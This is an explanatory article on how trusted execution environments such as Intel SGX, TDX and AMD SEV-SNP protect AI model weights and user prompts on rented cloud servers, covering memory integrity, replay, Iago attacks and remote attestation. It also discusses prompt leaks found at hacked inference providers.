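# Trusted execution environments for cloud-hosted AI: what they guarantee and what they assume

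## Running an AI model on someone else's computer

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer that shields the code and data inside it from all other software on the machine. Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA design TEEs into server chips, and cloud companies rent out machines that contain those chips. Computing inside a TEE is called confidential computing. It lets people put an AI model on a rented machine, or send questions to a model running there, with less need to trust the machine's operators. AI companies have recently taken it up. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the idea, and that smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already compete on it.

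### The path of a request

Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's letter into a chat window and asks for a summary. The model that writes it consists mostly of weights, which are learned numbers. Together with the model's architecture, they determine what it computes. A large model has too many weights to fit on the doctor's laptop, so they are stored on a server in a data centre. Running a trained model on a new input to get an output is called inference, and a company that sells this service is an inference provider.

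The laptop encrypts the letter and sends it either straight to the provider or first to an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which takes requests through one interface and forwards them to many providers. The provider decrypts the letter and passes it to its serving software, the program that manages the model. The serving software cuts the text into tokens (words and pieces of words), groups the request with those of other customers, and sends the batch to an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), which does the arithmetic. The accelerator keeps the model's weights in its own memory, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. It produces the summary one token at a time. The serving software turns the tokens back into text, which the provider encrypts and returns.

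Any layer that handles the letter in readable form can copy or change it. The serving software can read the whole exchange. A modified version could log every prompt, insert an extra instruction, or send the request to a smaller model and bill for the larger one. The operating system manages files and memory for every program, so it can read the serving software's memory and swap the file of weights before the model starts. Below the operating system, a cloud usually has a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into virtual machines and normally controls them all. It can read or overwrite any part of a virtual machine's memory, pause the virtual machine, or return it to an earlier state. Firmware, the low-level software stored on the chips, starts before everything else and can alter what starts next. The accelerator, which works directly on the prompt and the weights, also has its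 own firmware. Engineers call these layers, together with the libraries that programs use, the software stack, and the provider's administrators can log in to most of it.

Running a model on someone else's computer can expose the model as well as the user's data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the prompt, the generated tokens, the KV cache and the weights as unencrypted in the machine's memory and on the links between its chips. The possible readers it identifies are the hypervisor, the operating system, another customer on the same machine who has gained enough privilege, and anyone with physical access.

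Attackers do steal prompts this way. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos planted bait in about two million prompts to AI services. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details. From July to November 2026, each prompt carried unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, so any use of a link or key meant someone had read that prompt. Dragos found attackers inside three hosting providers. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and tried some of the keys within hours.

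Many of these requests had carried a flag for "zero data retention", a provider's promise not to keep prompts after answering them. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the aggregator afterwards dropped three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each one provider's access point for one model), some only as a precaution. Together AI notified its own customers of leaked prompts from June and July in *Security event* (2026).

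The method can't detect a thief who reads a prompt but never uses the bait, so three breaches is a minimum. The bait can reveal only that someone read a prompt, so the method would also have missed a provider that secretly altered replies or answered with a different model.

### Three parties and their fears

The model owner trained the model and holds the weights. The service provider runs the servers. The user sends prompts and acts on the replies. One company can fill two of these roles, as when an AI laboratory serves its own model. If the laboratory rents its servers from a cloud company, the cloud company is a second provider with its own access to the machine.

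The owner's greatest fear about the provider is that it will copy the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying and retrain it for purposes the owner forbids. Users may also try to steal the model by sending many prompts and using the replies to work out its parameters. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private inference, treats this kind of theft as out of scope, and a TEE on its own would do little to prevent it because the service is meant to answer such prompts. If a model's weights are already public, theft is not a concern, but the owner may still object to someone serving an altered version under the model's name.

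The user fears that the provider, or an intruder at the provider, will read or keep the prompt. A user who relies on the answer also worries that it comes from a different model or that someone has edited it on the way. The user may have doubts about the model's owner too, because the owner's model could be bad even if the provider runs an exact copy of it.

Providers also worry that a customer may attack the server through a request, or that a model owner may deliver software with security flaws. A provider that can read everything is responsible for any leak, which gives it a reason to want less access. The AI company Cohere sells a service that limits access in this way. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports Cohere's assurance that neither the cloud company nor Cohere itself can access customers' data.

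How much a design must defend against depends on how badly these parties are assumed to behave. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) assumes that both the cloud and its client are "honest but curious", meaning that each follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from the data it sees. It justifies this for the cloud on the grounds that customers would leave a provider they caught tampering. That is plausible for a large company as a whole, but much less so for one corrupt administrator, or for an intruder like those Dragos found, who has no customers to lose. The assumption also means that the design doesn't have to defend against tampering, such as swapping the model. *SpliTEE* likewise assumes that the provider can watch its GPU but that the GPU always computes as specified.

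### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Data exists in three states: at rest in storage, in transit over a network, and in use while a processor works on it. Encryption has long protected data in the first two states. Someone who steals a disk or taps the line between the doctor and the provider can't read the data without the keys.

The third state is harder to protect because the processor has to do arithmetic on the unencrypted numbers. Multiplying two values encrypted in the ordinary way gives nothing meaningful, so the server has to decrypt the prompt and the weights before it can use them. From then on, the readable data, and usually the key as well, are in memory that the operating system and hypervisor control, where stronger disk or network encryption doesn't protect them.

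Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a white paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the technology's industry group, rates the computing speed of homomorphic encryption as low, compared with medium to high for a TEE. It adds that homomorphic encryption cannot by itself ensure that the server carried out the right operations, so the server could run the wrong calculation on data it cannot read.

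### What a TEE takes out of the picture

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps data readable only inside a protected area of the machine. That area can hold part of one application, as in an Intel SGX enclave, or a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The host is the rest of the cloud machine, including its operating system, hypervisor and administrators.

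ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, explains the benefit of a TEE in terms of the trusted computing base, everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on a component, whether or not the component deserves trust. On an ordinary cloud server, the base includes the hardware, the host's operating system and hypervisor, and the customer's software. A TEE is supposed to reduce the base to the hardware, its firmware, and the software inside the protected area.

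Whether the smaller base is enough depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker is assumed to be able to do, what needs protection, and what is trusted. ANSSI distinguishes four possible attackers: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the chip's manufacturer or a member of its supply chain. TEEs exist chiefly to stop the malicious administrator, but ANSSI advises against relying on one when the provider itself may be hostile and mount targeted attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium says the technology should address basic physical attacks, such as listening in on the wires to memory, while ANSSI observes that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from those they undertake to resist. A buyer needs to know whether a particular product is meant to resist them.

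### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security engineers distinguish three properties that people often group together as "security". Confidentiality means nobody unauthorised can read the data. Integrity means nobody unauthorised has altered the code, data or results. Availability means the service runs when people need it.

A TEE aims to protect confidentiality and integrity, but it does not promise availability. The host still supplies the electricity, processor time and network connection, and ANSSI notes that whoever controls the host can shut down a virtual machine or the whole system. The Confidential Computing Consortium also says that current TEEs do not address attacks on availability. The host can therefore refuse to deliver a summary to the doctor, even if it cannot read the prompt or forge the summary.

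Of the two remaining properties, confidentiality gets most of the attention in marketing for private AI, but integrity matters at least as much to anyone who acts on a model's output. The Consortium calls integrity, rollback and replay attacks a grey area, which some vendors address and others leave out. Because integrity is too broad a term to use as it stands, this section divides it into five questions and adds a related sixth of a different kind.

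| Question | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the right code load? | The host starts serving software that logs prompts, or substitutes other weights |
| 2. Did anyone alter its memory? | The host overwrites weights or a prompt while the program runs |
| 3. Is that memory current? | The host puts back an older copy of the memory |
| 4. Did the operating system give it honest replies? | The host supplies a false time or the wrong file |
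| 5. Did the output really come from it? | The host sends the user a reply from another program |
| 6. Does the model behave well? | The host does nothing wrong, and the model gives a harmful answer |

Two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, provide much of the answer to the first and fifth questions. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, commonly 256 bits long. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In remote attestation, a chip hashes what the host loads into a TEE and signs the result, so a distant user can compare the hash with the one they expect. "Code" in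 the first question includes data that determines what the program does, such as the model's weights.

A system can pass one of the second and third questions and fail the other, although the two look alike. For example, the program might count the answers each customer has received and refuse further requests at a thousand. A host that cannot write a false number into protected memory might still save an encrypted copy of the memory in the morning and restore it at night. The restored copy decrypts correctly because the program did write it, and the count returns to its morning value. Preventing this requires freshness, which means that memory holds the latest value written and not an older one that an attacker put back.

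The fourth question arises because a program in a TEE cannot do everything for itself. An enclave depends on the host's operating system for files, network traffic and much else. A confidential virtual machine brings its own operating system inside, so the question applies instead to the hypervisor and the devices it presents. ANSSI explains that developers of ordinary operating system kernels assumed the hardware beneath them was trustworthy, and here it may not be. Researchers have repeatedly changed what a confidential virtual machine does, without touching its protected memory from outside, by having the hypervisor send it unexpected interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event.

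The host carries every message between the trusted execution environment (TEE) and the user, so a reply arriving from the right address is only weak evidence that it came from the TEE. The user needs a reply protected by a key that exists only inside the TEE, and evidence that the key belongs to the TEE.

All five questions concern interference from outside, but a genuine program can still contain vulnerabilities. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the technology does not protect against vulnerabilities in the software within the TEE. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source serving software on the company's machines, to run code on an inference server. On 8 November, the intruder could have observed requests being processed there, including those in confidential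 mode.

The sixth question arises because the model also runs inside the environment. The Consortium's white paper argues that confidentiality and integrity together assure users that the computations are correct, so they can trust the results. "Correct" here means that the specified program ran as specified. A doctor also wants to know whether the summary is accurate, and whether a sentence hidden in the patient's letter could make the model serve someone else's purpose. Assurances about the program and about the model's behavior are easy to confuse because the vocabulary overlaps. An attestation signed by a chip states which program the chip is running. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a guide to AI security, uses "attestation" for assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness, on the same page as its discussion of the hardware.

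## How SGX and confidential virtual machines isolate a running program

A processor can protect a program from the machine's own operating system by checking each use of the program's memory and encrypting whatever leaves the chip. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP all do both. SGX protects enclaves, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which affects how much software the user has to trust. None of the versions now sold for servers can detect every old copy of memory that an attacker puts back, although the first version of SGX could.

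### Building and entering an enclave

Processors with SGX first appeared in 2015. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes the original version in detail. The machine reserves a region of memory for enclaves and divides it into 4 KB pages. For each page, the processor records which enclave owns it, the address where it should appear, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it. The operating system still assigns pages to enclaves, but it must use special instructions that the processor checks.

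To create an enclave, the operating system runs an instruction that turns a free page into the enclave's control page. This page holds the enclave's size, address range and measurement, which is a hash of what the operating system loads. No software, including the enclave's own code, can read or write the control page. The operating system then copies in the program one page at a time, giving each an address and permissions. The enclave's code can run only after a final instruction fixes the measurement and ends loading.

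The operating system copies an enclave's initial pages from ordinary memory, so it can read everything in a new enclave. A model owner therefore can't ship an enclave with a decryption key already inside, and must send the key later, after checking the enclave's measurement remotely.

An application enters the enclave through another special instruction. The processor switches into enclave mode and jumps to an entry point that the enclave's author chose in advance, so a hostile application can't jump past a security check into the middle of the code. Enclave code has no more privilege than an ordinary application, so the cloud company can let customers load their own enclaves without giving them control of the machine.

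When an enclave finishes a task, it runs an exit instruction that leaves most of the processor's registers (its small internal stores) unchanged, so the enclave's code must first clear any secrets from them. An interrupt can also force an exit at any moment. The processor then saves the registers inside the enclave's memory and overwrites them with fixed values before the operating system's interrupt handler starts. The application can later resume the enclave from the saved state.

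### The check on memory access

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using page tables. The operating system still manages these tables under SGX. Without further checks, the operating system could swap the mappings of two of an enclave's pages, so that a call to the routine that refuses a request would run the routine that grants it.

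SGX prevents the operating system from swapping the addresses of an enclave's pages by checking each address translation before the processor stores it for reuse. *Intel SGX Protection Mechanism* (2017) lists the checks in order. If the processor is not in enclave mode, it blocks access to the protected region. On the processors Costan and Devadas studied, reads then return all ones and writes have no effect. In enclave mode, the processor checks whether the address is in the protected region, whether the operating system is in the middle of removing the page, and whether the page is of a type that software cannot access. It then checks that the running enclave owns the page. Finally, it checks that the virtual address matches the one recorded when the page was loaded, and swapped pages fail this check.

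The processor also requires every address in the enclave's range to map to protected memory. Otherwise the operating system could map those addresses to ordinary memory and read whatever the enclave wrote there.

SGX doesn't hide which memory pages an enclave uses. The operating system manages the page tables, so it can watch for page faults and sometimes infer what the program is doing. Costan and Devadas concluded that SGX's guarantees were too limited for a security-conscious developer to rely on it "in good conscience" for secure remote computation.

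### The counter tree

Access checks restrict software running on the processor, but they don't stop someone from reading or changing the memory chips directly. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the separate hardware unit that the original SGX used to protect against this. In the paper's threat model, only the inside of the processor package is trusted, and an attacker can read all of memory, change it, and put back old contents.

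Data travels between processor and memory in 64-byte cache lines. The engine gives each protected line a 56-bit version number. Each time the processor writes the line to memory, the version changes to a value not used before at that address. The engine mixes the address and version into the encryption, so writing the same data twice produces different ciphertext. It also uses a secret key to compute a short check value, called a tag, from the ciphertext, address and version. If any of these changes, the tag no longer matches.

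The version numbers don't all fit on the chip, so the engine stores them in ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore an old version number together with the old data. The engine therefore protects the version numbers with a tree of counters. It groups eight versions in a line and computes a tag for the group using a counter one level up. It protects groups of those counters in the same way, and so on up to a top level small enough to fit on the chip. Every write changes the counters along its path to the top.

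This example uses the program from the previous section that counts a customer's answers and stops at a thousand. For simplicity, it assumes the tree has one list of versions in memory and one counter on the chip.

| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's count, in encrypted form | 12 | 1,000 |
| Version of that line | 5 | 6 |
| List of versions in memory | 5, 9, 2, 7 | 6, 9, 2, 7 |
| Counter on the chip | 40 | 41 |

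The attacker saves the encrypted count and its tag in the morning and puts them back in the evening. When the program next reads the count, the engine computes a tag using version 6. The old tag was computed using version 5, so the tags don't match and the engine detects the attack.

A more careful attacker also restores the morning's list of versions and the list's tag. The count's tag is then correct for version 5, but the list's old tag was computed when the chip's counter was 40, and the counter is now 41. The attacker can't turn the counter back, so the engine detects this attack too. On any mismatch, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller, and the machine hangs until someone restarts it. The restart creates new keys, which makes the attacker's saved ciphertext useless.

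The attacker could also guess a tag, but each guess has only a 1 in 2<sup>56</sup> chance of being correct. Gueron estimates that an attacker using one machine would need about two million years on average to succeed, assuming each attempt requires a one-millisecond restart.

The tree reduced usable memory and slowed memory access. By default, the engine managed a region of 128 MB, of which 96 MB could hold enclave code and data. Most of the rest held versions and tags. When the engine's own cache held none of the tree's values, reading one line of data required fetching six lines from memory. Gueron ran a standard benchmark program on ten inputs and measured slowdowns of 2.2% to 14%, with an average of 5.5%. To isolate the slowdown caused by the engine, he chose a test that didn't swap pages in and out of the protected region.

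Enclaves larger than the protected memory needed swapping. The processor encrypted each page before moving it to ordinary memory and kept a version number for it in protected memory, so the operating system couldn't return a stale copy. Swapping took extra time. A language model with seven billion weights at two bytes each occupies 14 GB, about 140 times the protected memory available.

### What changed when SGX moved to large servers

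By around 2021, developers wanted to put whole applications inside enclaves, and cloud machines often had more than one processor. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why Intel gave up the tree it had used to check enclave memory. Each extra level would let the tree cover eight times as much memory but add another step to checking a line. Covering more memory without adding levels would require a larger top level on the chip.

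Third-generation Xeon Scalable processors support up to 512 GB of enclave memory each, or 1 TB in a two-processor machine, according to an Intel support note. At the ratio of on-chip storage to protected memory in Gueron's design, protecting 512 GB would take more than 20 MB of storage on the chip, up from 4 KB. Keeping the top level of the tree at 4 KB would instead require four or five more levels.

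Intel replaced the old engine with AES-XTS, a standard encryption method that needs no version numbers and adds little delay to each memory operation. But the old engine's tree had also protected enclaves against some software attacks. On a complicated server, two addresses can refer to the same physical location. If one lies outside the protected region, hostile software could use it to change an enclave's memory without triggering the access checks, a change the old engine would have detected at the next read.

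The new design catches it with one bit per cache line, stored in the spare space of error-correcting memory, that records whether the last write came through SGX. If ordinary software reads a line that SGX wrote, it gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the hardware treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The bit can't reveal when two addresses inside the protected region lead to the same memory location, so trusted firmware checks for this at startup.

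Johnson and colleagues compare the old and new designs. Both protect the confidentiality, integrity and freshness of memory against software attacks. Against an attacker with access to the hardware, the new design no longer protects integrity or freshness, and it keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees each piece of ciphertext only once. This was a reasonable tradeoff for a cloud company that wants to exclude its own administrators' software, but a worse one for a customer worried about people who can open the server.

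### The same plaintext gives the same ciphertext

AES-XTS is deterministic, so writing the same plaintext to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. A technical paper from Intel (2026) describes the method as a "codebook". The same plaintext produces different ciphertexts at different addresses, which prevents an attacker from comparing blocks across memory.

An attacker can still compare the ciphertext at one address at different times. AES-XTS encrypts a 64-byte cache line as four separate 16-byte blocks, and writing the same data to the same block again produces the same ciphertext. If a block holds only "yes" or "no", its ciphertext has only two possible values, so anyone watching the memory chips can tell when the answer changes. An attacker who learns the answer once can read every later one. Intel suggests that software add random data to such a block,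 but the data takes up space and must change on every write.

Replay also becomes simple. Suppose the program that counts answers runs on a server without the tree, and the attacker has a device on the wires to memory. The device records the ciphertext when the count is 12 and puts it back when the count reaches 1,000. The processor decrypts the old block with the same key and address and gets 12. The ownership bit doesn't reveal the swap, because SGX wrote both values. The program accepts the count and gives the customer another 988 answers.

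Integrity tags alone do not prevent replay. Some Intel servers offer "cryptographic integrity", which stores a 28- or 29-bit tag with each line of memory. The tag depends on the ciphertext, the address and the ownership bit, so it can reveal a block that an attacker has altered or moved. But it does not depend on a version number, so old ciphertext still matches its old tag if an attacker restores both. Intel's 2026 paper lists no protection against physical replay, with or without the tag. According to Intel (2025), the feature is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores.

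### Protecting a whole virtual machine

SGX normally requires developers to divide an application into a part inside the enclave and a part outside. TDX and SEV-SNP avoid this work by protecting a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but the hardware limits what the hypervisor can do with memory it has assigned to the virtual machine.

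In TDX, the hypervisor starts and runs confidential virtual machines through the TDX module, Intel software that operates in a protected processor mode the hypervisor cannot enter. The module controls the page tables for each machine's private memory. Each virtual machine has its own encryption key, and the upper bits of a memory address carry a number that selects the key. The processor rejects the numbers reserved for TDX when it is outside the module's protected mode, so the hypervisor can't use a customer's key to decrypt their data.

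TDX also uses an ownership bit for each cache line. If the hypervisor reads private memory, it gets a fixed pattern, so it can't save the ciphertext for later. Its writes succeed but clear the bit. When the virtual machine next reads that line, the processor returns an error signal with a fixed pattern instead of the hypervisor's data. A hostile hypervisor can therefore destroy data and crash the virtual machine, but it can't make the machine accept a forged or old value in this way.

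AMD's earlier designs encrypted a virtual machine's memory, but AMD (2022) acknowledges in slides that the host could still corrupt that memory, restore old contents or rearrange pages. SEV-SNP, which AMD (2020) described in a white paper, adds a table of page ownership called the reverse map table. AMD lists SEV-SNP as available from its EPYC 7003 processors onwards.

The machine has one reverse map table, with an entry for each 4 KB page available to virtual machines. The entry records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine or AMD's security processor. According to enclaive's *Reverse Map Table*, only the owner may write to a page. When the hypervisor tries to write to a customer's page, the processor finds another owner in the table and blocks the write. This also stops software from restoring an old block, since that would require a write.

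The table also prevents the hypervisor from rearranging pages, which it could otherwise do without writing to them. Each entry records the address at which the virtual machine expects to find the page. If the hypervisor redirects address 2000 to the page that belongs at 3000, the processor finds 3000 in that page's entry and stops the access. The hypervisor might instead supply a new page for address 2000, but the virtual machine must approve each new page before using it. If the machine's software approves each address only once, it will detect the substitution.

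The table restricts writes more tightly than reads. AMD lists a feature called ciphertext hiding for its EPYC 8005 line. On processors without it, the hypervisor can read a virtual machine's encrypted pages and watch for repeated ciphertext. TDX and the server version of SGX return a fixed value for such reads. AMD relies on its security processor to protect the table while the machine sets it up. In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) broke SEV-SNP by attacking that setup phase.

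Neither AMD nor Intel promises freshness against physical attack. In 2021 slides, Brijesh Singh of AMD said that SEV-SNP does not protect against attacks on a running machine's data buses. Intel's white paper on TDX excludes physical replay, though it says TDX offers some defence against an attacker who modifies or moves memory contents. Intel is more cautious in its 2026 table, which lists partial integrity protection against physical attacks when cryptographic integrity is on and none when it is off.

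### How much software the user has to trust

The trusted computing base of SGX looks small. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the processor and the program inside the enclave, but "the processor" includes its internal code and, on servers, the firmware that checks memory at startup. The operating system stays outside, so an attacker who takes over its core, the kernel, gains only powers that SGX's designers already assumed the attacker had.

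The user of a confidential virtual machine depends on the guest operating system, including its kernel, drivers and background services, as well as on the application. With TDX, the user also depends on Intel's module, and with SEV-SNP, on the firmware of AMD's security processor. One virtual machine runs only a fraction of Linux's tens of millions of lines of source code, but a flaw in the guest kernel can expose every prompt and weight in the virtual machine's memory without the hardware reporting a problem.

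This advantage of SGX shrinks when developers put large applications into enclaves. Duy and colleagues describe several systems for doing so, including Haven, Graphene-SGX and SCONE, which protects services packaged in Docker containers. An enclave that holds a machine-learning framework and all its libraries may still exclude the host's kernel, but it is too large for one person to review.

### Iago attacks

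An enclave still relies on the operating system for files and network traffic, even though it is meant to be protected from that system. Intel's developer guide for SGX warns that a function outside the enclave may return unexpected values or fail to do what the enclave requested. Researchers call the deliberate use of such replies an Iago attack, after the character who deceives Othello.

For example, a program in an enclave asks the operating system for memory outside the enclave to hold data from the network. The operating system replies with an address inside the enclave, in the area where the program records which instruction to run next. The program copies the incoming data to that address and overwrites its own record. An attacker who also chose the data now controls what the program does. The processor's checks all pass because every write came from inside the enclave.

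The enclave can prevent this attack by checking the reply. It can confirm that the new memory lies entirely outside its own address range, or that a message's reported length fits the space set aside for it. It should copy a value into protected memory before checking it, because the operating system could otherwise change the value between the check and its use.

A library operating system reduces the number of host replies that a program in an enclave must check. It is a set of libraries inside the enclave that do much of an operating system's work, such as allocating memory, and send the host a smaller set of requests. Graphene-SGX works this way. The drawback is that the extra libraries enlarge the trusted computing base.

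Checking the format of the operating system's replies won't catch every false one. For example, if the system reports 9 a.m. when it is 5 p.m., the reply is still correctly formatted. The program needs another source for the time, such as a signed message from a time server, though the host can delay that message. Files are easier to verify because the enclave can encrypt and tag them with its own key, so a file from elsewhere will fail the check. But an old file that the enclave wrote will pass unless the program keeps a version number somewhere the host can't reset.

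In a confidential virtual machine, the guest kernel handles applications' requests for memory and files, which removes most of the classic Iago attacks on them. The kernel still depends on the hypervisor for virtual devices and interrupts. Singh's slides list defences against malicious interrupts and false reports about the processor's features, but some SEV-SNP features need guest support. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption*, a guest without that support stops during startup if the hypervisor has turned on such a feature.

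### The systems compared

The table compares the systems on the first four integrity questions from the previous section. "Software" means the host's software, and "physical" means someone with access to the wires or memory chips.

| Question | Original SGX | SGX on current servers | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the right code load? | Measurement of the enclave | Measurement of the enclave | Measurement of the initial virtual machine | Measurement of the initial virtual machine |
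| 2. Did anyone alter its memory? | Blocks software; detects physical changes | Blocks software; physical protection partial at best | Detects changes by software; physical protection partial at best | Blocks software; no promise against attacks on a running machine's memory bus |
| 3. Is that memory current? | Yes, against software and physical replay | Against software only | Against software only | Against software only |
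| 4. Did the operating system give it honest replies? | No guarantee; the enclave must check | No guarantee; the enclave must check | Guest kernel is inside; hypervisor's replies need checks | Guest kernel is inside; hypervisor's replies need checks |

Intel dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors with the 11th and 12th generations of Core, but it still sells and supports it on servers. *CCX* (2026), which presents a way to run existing SGX applications on Arm chips, describes SGX as available on most Intel server processors. TDX also depends on SGX, because an SGX enclave signs the evidence that a TDX machine sends to remote users.

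## How attestation identifies the code and releases the model's key

A remote user can't see whether a server's memory protection is on or which program it protects. Remote attestation provides evidence of both, which the user checks before sending a prompt. A model's owner can make the same check before releasing the key to the weights. The evidence covers only what was hashed. In 2026, researchers also showed that several systems had failed to tie the evidence securely to the network connection.

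### Hashing a program as it loads

The measurement is a running hash, which the processor updates each time the host adds a page of memory to the TEE:

M<sub>0</sub> = 0

M<sub>i</sub> = H(M<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ a<sub>i</sub> ‖ p<sub>i</sub> ‖ c<sub>i</sub>)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. For page i, a is the address, p is the permissions and c is the contents. The value after the last page is the measurement. SEV-SNP follows this formula closely, with a 384-bit hash. SGX feeds the same kinds of information into a single 256-bit hash calculation, adding each page's contents 256 bytes at a time.

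Each step includes the previous result, so the host can't add, drop or reorder a page without changing the final measurement. Swapping the addresses of two routines changes it too. Anyone with a copy of the program can repeat the calculation on their own computer to learn which measurement to expect.

In a confidential virtual machine, the initial measurement may cover only the virtual firmware. The firmware then hashes the boot loader before starting it, the boot loader hashes the kernel, and so on. Each stage adds its result to a register using the same kind of running hash. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes this process in Cocos AI, their platform for computing on several parties' data. The Cocos AI client checks registers that cover the firmware, boot loader, kernel and initial file system.

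A measurement describes the program as it was when it loaded. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running program, such as the SGLang flaw at NEAR AI, the measurement doesn't change.

### What the chip signs

The host could answer a request for evidence with an old report, or pair a genuine report with an encryption key of its own. A nonce and a fresh public key prevent this. The nonce, n, is a random number that the user's laptop generates and uses once. The program in the TEE creates a new key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory, and asks the hardware to sign a report that covers the public key, pk:

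d = H(pk ‖ n)

R = (M, firmware version, debug setting, chip identifier, d)

σ = Sign(k<sub>chip</sub>, R)

R is the report, σ is the signature, and k<sub>chip</sub> is a private signing key that the program can't read. Cocos AI uses a 64-byte nonce and a 512-bit hash, which exactly fills the report's field for the program's own data. It creates a new key pair for every connection. Mithril Security's *Identifying a Critical Attestation Bypass Vulnerability in Apache Teaclave* explains that only the enclave can put the hash of its key into its own report, so the hash connects the key to the measured program.

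The verifier, which can be the user's laptop or a server belonging to the model's owner, then makes these checks:

1. Follow the certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's root key, and reject any that the manufacturer has revoked.
2. Check the signature σ with the chip's public key.
3. Compute H(pk ‖ n) from the key just received and the nonce just sent, and compare it with d.
4. Compare M with a list of approved measurements.
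5. Check that the firmware is recent enough and that debug mode, which lets the host inspect the TEE, is off.
6. Continue only in a way that requires the matching private key, for example by encrypting the next message to pk.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. On an AMD server, the chip's own key signs the report. An intermediate AMD key signs the certificate for the chip's key, and AMD's root key signs the certificate for the intermediate key. The verifier already has a copy of the root public key. Intel's certificate chain also ends at a root key that Intel controls. The verifier therefore has to trust the chip maker, and none of the verifier's checks can detect a chip maker that certifies a false key. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) demonstrated on Intel TDX that an attack on the hardware can also produce a forged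 report that passes the checks.

### From encrypted weights to an encrypted prompt

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design that uses attestation to protect both the model and the prompt. Suppose an AI laboratory wants to run its model on a rented server, and the doctor from the earlier example wants a summary of a patient's letter.

The laboratory first encrypts the weights with a random data key and puts the encrypted file in cloud storage. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key held by a key management service, which is software that stores keys and controls who may use them. The wrapped data key can be stored with the weights because it is useless without the master key. The key service processes only the short data key, not the huge file of weights.

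On the rented server, the provider's software loads the enclave and passes it the encrypted weights. The enclave contains no secrets yet. It can communicate only through a tunnel to the host, which forwards its messages to storage, the key service and users. The enclave creates a key pair, gets a signed report covering its public key, and sends the report and the wrapped data key to the key service.

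The key service checks the report. If the measurement is on its approved list, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host forwards this message but can't read it. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the laboratory's weights and loads the model. The machine's administrators can't read the weights, provided that the hardware and the enclave's program work as intended.

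The doctor's laptop requests a report with its own nonce, makes the same checks, and encrypts the letter so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave runs the model and encrypts the summary for the laptop. The provider sees the size and timing of the messages but not their contents.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement, in which the provider decrypts the user's prompt and passes it to the enclave. This still protects the model's weights from the provider, but not the prompt. A company can therefore truthfully advertise that its model runs in a TEE while its own servers read every prompt, so users need to know where their prompts are decrypted.

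### Who controls the key service

An attacker who can change the key service's list of approved code can get the model's key without breaking the enclave. The paper compares three places to run the service.

The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient option and may already support enclave measurements. But the cloud company is technically able to use the keys it stores. An intruder who takes over the laboratory's administrator account could also find the encrypted weights, edit the access policy and decrypt them. Running the key service on the laboratory's own machine avoids giving the cloud company that power, but the laboratory must build the service securely, protect its connection to the enclave and validate attestation reports correctly. The key service can also run inside the TEE, which keeps the master key there too. This is difficult where a TEE has no permanent storage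 of its own, because a key held only in memory disappears on restart.

The approved list also needs to exclude old versions with known flaws. If researchers find a flaw in an old version of the enclave program, an attacker can run that version, obtain the data key through a valid attestation, and then exploit the flaw. The old program's signature and measurement are genuine, so only removing its measurement from the list will stop the attack. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights.

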